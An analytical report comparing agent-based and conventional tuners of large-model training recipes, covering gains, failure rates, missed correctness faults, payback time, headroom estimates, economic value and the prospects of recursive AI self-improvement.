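Fan and colleagues gave several tuners the same GPU-hour budget on MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.5, with three campaigns each. The tuners included OptiCo, a 2026 system in which four language-model agents adjust 11 settings, and Bayesian optimisation with a memory filter, which skips recipes it predicts won't fit in memory.

| Tuner | MiniMax-M2 gain | GPU-hours | GLM-4.5 gain | GPU-hours |
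|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | 164.2% | 203 | 33.9% | 669 |
| OptiCo | 22.4% | 386 | 0% | 1,407 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 46.6% | 492 | 1.8% | 1,675 |
| Bayesian optimisation with memory filter | 55.5% | 489 | 3.9% | 1,695 |
| Random search | 32.7% | 487 | 7.8% | 1,688 |

On both models, more than half of random search's launches failed. The memory filter cut failures under Bayesian optimisation from 53% to 4% on MiniMax-M2 and from 39% to 5% on GLM-4.5, but most of the remaining GLM-4.5 tests were too slow to finish. OptiCo could have reached a GLM-4.5 recipe within 2% of ATTUNE's best, because its list included all the necessary settings except interleaving, but it never tried the right combination.

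The evidence for ATTUNE's advantage is weaker on GLM-4.5. One random search gained 23.4% there, slightly more than the worst of ATTUNE's three campaigns. ATTUNE also started with a catalogue built partly from work on a newer model in the same family. The test doesn't separate better search from better prior knowledge, but a second experiment does so to some extent. Fan and colleagues removed one part of ATTUNE at a time and ran five campaigns per version on two smaller models:

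| Version | Gain on GLM-4.7-Flash | Gain on Nemotron-3-Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.0% | 49.4% |
| Without the skill | 66.9% | 42.9% |
| Limited to OptiCo's 11 settings | 18.1% | 48.6% |
| Without logs and profiles | 73.4% | 47.5% |

The agent kept most of its gain without the skill, though half of its launches failed. Limiting it to OptiCo's settings made its results much worse on GLM-4.7-Flash, where those settings didn't include the most valuable change, which was to stop offloading the optimiser. The limit made almost no difference on Nemotron-3-Nano, where the settings did include the best changes. The effect of removing logs and profiles was too small to distinguish from chance.

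The skill's catalogue also contained errors. Fan and colleagues later checked 155 of its lessons against the records of the original campaigns and found 31 wrong. Another 34 needed rewriting, and only 71 were both correct and general. One wrong lesson, about turning off tensor parallelism, kept a GLM-4.5 campaign from finding the best layout. People now review each lesson before adding it to the catalogue.

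### When the search pays for itself

Tuning uses GPU time that could have gone to training. To find when a faster recipe has repaid this time, divide the GPU-hours spent on the search by the GPU-hours saved per day:

payback in days = search GPU-hours / (GPUs × 24 × (1 − 1/(1 + gain)))

For GLM-4.5, the average search took 669 GPU-hours and the average gain was 0.339. The new recipe does the same work in 1/1.339 = 74.7% of the time, so it saves 25.3%. On 128 GPUs, that is 128 × 24 × 0.253 = 778 GPU-hours a day:

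669 / 778 = 0.86 days

Each job therefore recovers the cost of the search within a day of training on the new recipe, except Llama 3.1 405B, which takes 2.0 days because its gain was smaller. The calculation leaves out the cost of the language model, which was about $112 per GLM-4.5 campaign. It also assumes that the speedup measured over ten training steps continues, as it did for 1,000 steps in the one longer test, on MiniMax-M2.

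The size of the cluster doesn't directly affect how long a training run takes to recover the time spent on a search. The GLM-4.5 search used the equivalent of 669/128 = 5.2 hours of the whole cluster. A search that used 5.2 hours of a 10,000-GPU cluster and produced the same gain would take just as long to recover. The size of the gain matters much more. With a gain of 1%, recovering those 5.2 hours would take about 22 days, so tuning an already mature recipe makes sense only for a long run or one a team will repeat.

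### Faults that the checks missed

Fan and colleagues tested the correctness checks on runs they already knew to be correct or faulty. The checks accepted all 460 legitimate runs. They also caught all 29 faulty configurations and all five code faults that affected the forward pass, such as labels shifted by one token. But they missed the other nine code faults, most of which affected only how the model updates its parameters. In five of the nine, GPUs failed to combine some of their gradients. In two, the loss lacked the term that balances work among the experts.

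Most of these faults are in the model's updates, so they can't affect ATTUNE's comparison, which uses the loss at the first step, before any update. Only one fault, a shifted loss mask, changed that loss, and it did so by only 2%, about as much as the largest legitimate change.

Checking the loss at later steps doesn't solve the problem. At the second step, eight of the nine faults changed the loss by at most 0.05%. After that, even identical recipes can diverge, by up to 16.5% at the fourth step on one model. The size of the first gradient is no better a test, because legitimate changes could reduce it by 68% or increase it tenfold.

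These faults matter less for ATTUNE than for an agent that writes code, but a setting can still trigger a hidden bug in the framework. Fan and colleagues found that dividing GLM-4.5 into 32 pipeline stages halved the loss term that balances the experts, without changing the first loss that ATTUNE compares. ATTUNE now rejects this setting, but only because somebody found the problem and added it to the list. A new version of the framework could contain similar bugs that nobody has listed.

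Fan and colleagues also ran a longer, and therefore better, test on only one recipe, MiniMax-M2's. Over the last 100 of 1,000 steps, the loss with the tuned recipe differed from the loss with the original by 0.89% on average, while two runs of the tuned recipe differed from each other by 0.93%. Tuning therefore changed the loss no more than rerunning the same recipe did, which meets a reasonable standard for equivalent training.

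### A performance model instead of trial runs

AMD's Primus Tuning Agent avoids most trial runs by predicting a recipe's speed from measurements on at most eight GPUs. This works because a large model repeats the same few types of layer. If a recipe needs 32 GPUs, with four pipeline stages and the experts spread over eight GPUs, the system can remove the pipeline and reduce the number of experts until the test fits on one GPU, while keeping the amount of expert work per GPU the same. It then times one layer of each type, simulates the pipeline schedule and adds the estimated communication time.

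Raina and colleagues compared 16 such predictions with measured speeds and found errors of less than 10%. The error was 4.7% for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs. For choosing a recipe, ranking the recipes correctly matters more than predicting their exact speeds. In three tests with seven to nine recipes each, the recipe predicted to be fastest was always the fastest when measured. Across the tests, three pairs were ranked in the wrong order, and the measured speeds in each pair were within 9% of each other.

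For Mixtral, the system first tried 12 recipes from a fixed plan, mostly changing one setting at a time. A language model then proposed combinations. The system rejected 7 of the 30 candidates based on estimated memory use, before they used any GPU time. Raina and colleagues say the search took about 30 minutes on one server. The best recipe reached 4,402 tokens per second per GPU on 32 GPUs, which was 27% faster than AMD's published result but below the predicted 4,908.

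However, the new recipe used 8-bit arithmetic and the published one used 16-bit. In the same paper's measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, the 8-bit job was 47% faster than the 16-bit one, although their batch sizes also differed. The lower precision could explain the whole 27%. Raina and colleagues also didn't check whether the 8-bit recipe trained the model equally well. A result for GPT-OSS-120B is more convincing because both recipes used 16-bit arithmetic. The chosen recipe was 20% faster than the reference, mainly because it avoided recomputation, but it is unclear how well tuned the reference was.

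Much of the predicted 50% gain for DeepSeek-V3 came from making the batch eight times as large, which changes how the model learns. ATTUNE's checks would have rejected that change.

Predictions with errors of several percent are accurate enough to rule out recipes that are slow or don't fit in memory, but they can't reliably choose between two good recipes that differ by 3%. ATTUNE's trial runs are designed to make that choice. A tuner could therefore use predictions to narrow thousands of recipes to a handful, then use its GPU-hours to measure those.

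## How much is left to recover, and what it is worth

ATTUNE's gains ranged from 0% to 164%, and the other cases varied even more. The table below compares nine cases. Small training scripts, ForgeTrain and ATTUNE have two rows each because their starting points differed greatly. A baseline counts as mature if experts had already tuned it for the same model and hardware.

| Case | Baseline | Maturity | Gain on the part | Gain on the whole |
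|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings on Google's TPUs | XLA's defaults | mature rules, untuned jobs | 5–15% | at most 3–9% of training chip time |
| Matrix-multiplication library, rewritten by hand | Intel's library | mature | −11% to 17% | – |
| Attention kernel (AVO) | FlashAttention-4 | mature | 3% on average, 10.5% at best | 0.2–0.5% |
| Whole runs on the H100 during 2024 | NVIDIA's January software | young | – | 57% |
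| Tiling rule (AlphaEvolve) | Google experts' rule | mature | 23% | 1% |
| Machine-written kernels | PyTorch's smaller operations | mixed | 23.5% where they helped | about 1% |
| Small training scripts, Anthropic's CPU test | Anthropic's starting code | immature | – | 52-fold |
| Small training scripts, NanoGPT optimiser contest | best human entry | mature | – | 2% fewer steps |
| New framework (ForgeTrain), dense models on the H100 | Megatron-LM | mature | – | 4.7–9.1% |
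| New framework (ForgeTrain), Ascend chips | MindSpeed or PyTorch | less mature | – | 15.5–33.2% |
| Settings (ATTUNE), same job and chips | NVIDIA's benchmark recipes | mature | – | 7.2–26.4% |
| Settings (ATTUNE), other job or chips | public recipes | immature | – | 33.9–164.2% |

### Gains and the maturity of the baseline

Gains are generally smaller on mature baselines. Three projects each ran one system on baselines of different maturity, and all three found this pattern. Chen and colleagues gained at most 10.5% over FlashAttention-4 but made GatedDeltaNet, a less heavily tuned kernel, up to 4.1 times as fast. The last four rows show similar contrasts for ForgeTrain and ATTUNE. Comparisons between projects are weak evidence, because the projects used different agents, budgets and measures.

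Llama 3.1 70B started with the highest MFU of the four NVIDIA recipes that Fan and colleagues tuned, yet it gained the most, 26%. Amazon's production recipes also gained 1.7 times on average, although the company's own experts had already tuned them. A baseline tuned by experts is therefore not necessarily near its limit.

By contrast, the recipes for Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral had plenty of room to improve after their move to different software, but the Llama recipe gained only 7% and the Mixtral recipe gained nothing. Part of the lost time was in the framework's code, which ATTUNE can't edit. The gain therefore depends both on how much time is being lost and on whether the tool can change the part of the stack that causes the loss.

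### Headroom from above

Dividing a plausible ceiling by the present MFU gives an estimate of the remaining headroom. Ceilings of 70 and 80% are reasonable for dense models at a fixed precision. *ForgeTrain* timed matrix multiplications with both its own kernels and NVIDIA's, and they reached 62 to 83% of the H100's peak. The best attention kernels reach about 75%. An MFU of 80% would therefore require nearly the fastest known kernels throughout the step, with all other work running at the same time. If other work takes an eighth of the step, the ceiling falls to 0.80 × 7/8 = 70%, which is close to the 68% PyTorch's developers reported for a 7-billion-parameter model.

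| Present MFU | Ceiling of 70% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8 times as fast | 3.2 times |
| 40% | 1.75 times | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

On the H100, even 80% is probably too high for a long run, because the chip slowed to 74% of its nominal clock under sustained load. The top row is also less realistic than the others, because many runs near 25% train mixture-of-experts models, where communication can take longer than the computation it could overlap with. Engineers would have to change the model or the network to get such a run to 70%.

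The next question is how much of this headroom agents have recovered so far. With 70% as the ceiling, each pair of MFU figures gives a share:

share of the gap closed = (new MFU − old MFU) / (70% − old MFU)

ForgeTrain's agent raised a mixture-of-experts model's efficiency from 23.5% to 27.6%, closing 4.1/46.5 = 9% of the gap to 70%. It raised an 8-billion-parameter dense model's efficiency from 48.7% to 51.2%, closing 2.5/21.3 = 12% of the gap. These shares are similar, although the relative gains were 17.7% and 5.2%. Across ForgeTrain's seven tests and ATTUNE's eight public recipes, the share of the gap closed ranges from 0 to 29%, with a median of about 9%.

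Much of the decline in gains therefore occurs because a mature run has a smaller gap to close and a higher starting MFU to divide the improvement by. Closing 9% of the gap would make a run at 25% MFU about 16% faster, a run at 40% about 7% faster, and a run at 50% about 4% faster. These figures are for a single tuning effort with 2026 agents. Repeated efforts or better agents could close more of the gap, but nobody has shown how quickly the returns would fall.

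### Headroom from below

The other way is to add up plausible gains on each part of the step. *ForgeTrain*'s profile of a model with half a billion parameters gives the shares of computing time as 55.9% for matrix multiplication, 16.6% for attention, 24.4% for elementwise operations and 3.1% for everything else. Suppose agents make the first three 3%, 5% and 30% faster:

new time = 0.559/1.03 + 0.166/1.05 + 0.244/1.30 + 0.031 = 0.920

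speedup = 1/0.920 = 1.09

The computation becomes about 9% faster. That leaves out communication and failures, which need assumptions of their own:

| Quantity | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 3% faster | ForgeTrain's kernels ran from 7% slower to 5% faster than NVIDIA's |
| Attention | 5% faster | AVO averaged 3% going forward; ForgeTrain gained 5% going backward |
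| Elementwise operations | 30% faster | generated kernels gained a median of 23.5%, but on only 22 of 56 problems |
| Communication and idle time | 15% of the step, cut by a third | a guess; ByteDance's engineers shortened steps by 7–13% with better overlap |
| Goodput | from 90% to 93% | Llama 3 exceeded 90%; ByteDance reported 97% on another run |

Including communication, the step takes 0.85 × 0.920 + 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.882 of its original time, so it runs 13% faster. The improved goodput raises the total gain to about 17%.

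The assumption about elementwise operations matters most, since they account for 70% of the time saved in computation. If agents instead gained 23.5% on 22/56 of the elementwise work and nothing on the rest, computation would become about 4% faster. Elementwise operations also matter less in larger models. If matrix multiplication takes four times as long relative to everything else, as it might in a model four times as wide, the four shares become roughly 83.5%, 6.2%, 9.1% and 1.2%. The same improvements make computation 5% faster instead of 9%, and the total gain falls from 17% to 14%.

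For a dense run at 40% MFU, a total gain of about 15% is possible but somewhat optimistic. Excluding the part from goodput, this gain would raise MFU to between 44 and 45%, closing 13 to 18% of the gap to a 70% ceiling. That share is larger than in the median test but smaller than in the best ones.

### One-off and recurring gains

A team can remove each inefficiency only once, but new chips and model designs keep introducing others. Automation can therefore help repeatedly by making each new system efficient sooner, even if human engineers would eventually have made it just as fast.

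Suppose a new chip starts at 70% of the efficiency that its software will eventually reach, and engineers close the gap evenly over 12 months. If the chip remains the main training hardware for 24 months, its average efficiency is 85% of the eventual level in the first year and 100% in the second, or 92.5% overall. In general:

share of output lost = (1 − s) × t / (2C)

Here s is the starting efficiency, t is the time taken to close the efficiency gap, and C is the length of the cycle. With t = 12 months and C = 48 months, the loss is 0.3 × 12/48 = 7.5%. If agents cut t to 2 months, the loss falls to 1.25% and average output rises from 92.5% to 98.75% of the eventual level, a gain of 6.8%.

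The 70% starting point is plausible. In Patel and Nishball's H100 benchmark, training at the start of 2024 ran at 63% of the speed it reached that December in 16-bit precision, and at 75% in 8-bit. NVIDIA's GB300 figures, as reported by Digital Citizen, imply a starting point of 66%, though some of the speedup since then may have come from lower precision.

The length of the cycle is less certain. NVIDIA describes its product roadmap as annual. A company that moved all its training to a new chip every year would gain about 15% from the faster start, while one that used each chip for four years would gain only 3%. Most companies run several generations of chips at once, so their gains would fall in between.

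Two months is also optimistic. AVO's agent needed only a week, but it started from the experts' FlashAttention-4 code. Unless agents could write good first versions themselves, progress would still be limited by how fast people write them.

The 7% gain recurs with each cycle but does not compound. After three cycles, output is still 7% higher than it would have been with slower tuning, not 23% higher (1.07³ ≈ 1.23). The gain also overlaps with the 15% estimated for a single run, because engineers would have later fixed some of the faults that agents would fix in that run.

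### What a 10% gain is worth

*ForgeTrain* values a 10% improvement in training performance at $70 billion or more a year, based on about $700 billion of industry spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. The calculation treats the whole sum as an annual training cost, although the equipment lasts for several years and also runs finished models for customers. Even if the whole sum were an annual training cost, the estimate would be slightly too high, because a run that is 10% faster takes 1/1.1 = 90.9% of the time and so saves 9.1%.

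A 10% speedup would save $70 billion a year only if the industry spent about $770 billion a year on training. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all its computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. If OpenAI used all of that for training, the same speedup would save it about $4.5 billion.

Company accounts give a rough idea of training's share. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion (42%) went to training. If 42% of the $700 billion were annual training cost, the saving would be about $27 billion. That is probably still much too high, since large cloud companies also buy this equipment for other customers and uses.

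The final runs that produce released models cost far less. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate their share of research and development computing at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never release. If final runs took 10 to 23% of the generous training total, making only those runs 10% faster would save roughly $3 billion to $6 billion.

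Judging by these shares, agents could save more on experiments than on final runs. Of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, about $500 million went to final runs. A 10% speedup would have saved about $45 million on the final runs and $410 million on everything else. Denain and Wu note that experiments also tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, so there is more to recover. But part of that waste comes from failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Faster kernels can't recover this time, though an agent that diagnoses faults quickly might recover some of it.

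### Smaller bills or larger runs

Whether companies keep any of this money depends on what they do with the time they save. When training becomes 15% faster, a given run costs 13% less. If the company then does 15% more training, its spending doesn't change. If it does even more, because some runs that were too expensive before are now worthwhile, its spending rises. Economists call this increase in training a rebound effect.

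The largest AI companies are much more likely to use efficiency gains for larger runs and more experiments than to cut their bills. OpenAI plans to roughly triple its computing budget from 2025 to 2026. At that rate, 15% more computing is worth about six and a half weeks of growth. A company growing that fast is probably limited by how much computing it can get, so it would use any GPU time it saved. A smaller company with one model to train might well spend less instead.

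Another reason to use the efficiency gain for more training is that runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, they will reach that limit around 2027. After that, companies will need more chips or faster training to keep enlarging their runs. With a stack that is 15% faster, they could complete a run in nine months that would otherwise take more than ten.

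### Comparison with algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how fast this progress is. The table shows how long progress at each rate would take to match two engineering gains: the 15% estimated for a single run, and the doubling of speed that would come from raising MFU from 40% to a ceiling of 80%.

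| Estimate | Progress per year | Time to match 15% | Time to match a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 4.1 months | 20.5 months |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5 times | 1.8 months | 9.1 months |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.5 months | 7.6 months |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.3 months | 6.6 months |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 0.7 months | 3.6 months |

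By most of these estimates, algorithmic progress delivers as much efficiency in one or two months as agents could plausibly recover from a dense run's stack. Even a perfect stack would be worth less than a year of progress at frontier scale.

Faster execution adds usable compute straight away, whereas some algorithmic improvements work well only in large runs and may deliver little until companies have more compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which algorithms have advanced far ahead of the available compute, and effective compute grows with the square of training compute. A 15% faster stack would then increase effective compute by 32%.

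### Whether the gains could feed on themselves

Faster training could help produce better models, which could then speed up research, including research on faster training. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. In their basic model, this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

loop strength = return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability

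Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both rates to be threefold a year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale. The third quantity is about 6.5 on that scale, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 × ln 2 = 4.5 points.

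The remaining quantity, the effect of capability on research, must therefore exceed 1/6.5 = 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which Anthropic's models had gained 16 points. If Claude gave them no productivity gain at the start of that period, this works out to 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. That is below the 15% threshold and implies a loop strength of about 0.56, even though Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate.

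At that strength, the loop amplifies a one-off gain but does not produce continuing growth. A 15% faster stack is equivalent to 15% more training compute, which adds 6.5 × ln 1.15 = 0.9 ECI points, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. At 9% per point, research becomes about 8% more productive and in time yields about 8% more algorithmic efficiency. That gain feeds back in the same way, with each round 0.56 times the size of the last in logarithmic terms, so the total approaches 38%. The calculation leaves out the direct benefit of faster experiments, which would raise the total.

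Efficiency work is a particularly poor source of lasting acceleration because the possible gains are so limited. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel at 50% efficiency can only double in speed. They also show that progress stalls when AI improves only one of two necessary processes, a result they call a "growth spurt". If the costs of the two processes add up, improving one eventually makes almost no difference, as in Amdahl's law. Agents are likely to be especially good at optimising code because the results are easy to check, so training speed could well improve rapidly without similar gains in finding new architectures or better data.

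There are also reasons to take a sustained acceleration seriously. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the effect is probably growing. If the same fourfold gain had come over the last nine points, it would have met the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

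The threshold is also uncertain. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the evidence for each possible bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments, is not overwhelming.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a reason not to rely on the visible pace of progress. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In its model, improvements can begin to amplify themselves before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without this feedback taking over. In the simplest version, higher baseline research productivity speeds up progress without changing whether it is self-amplifying. A faster training stack could have that effect,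 so a jump in training speed would be little evidence of how close progress is to amplifying itself. The increase in research output with each new model would be a more useful measure, but companies have not published the data needed to calculate it.
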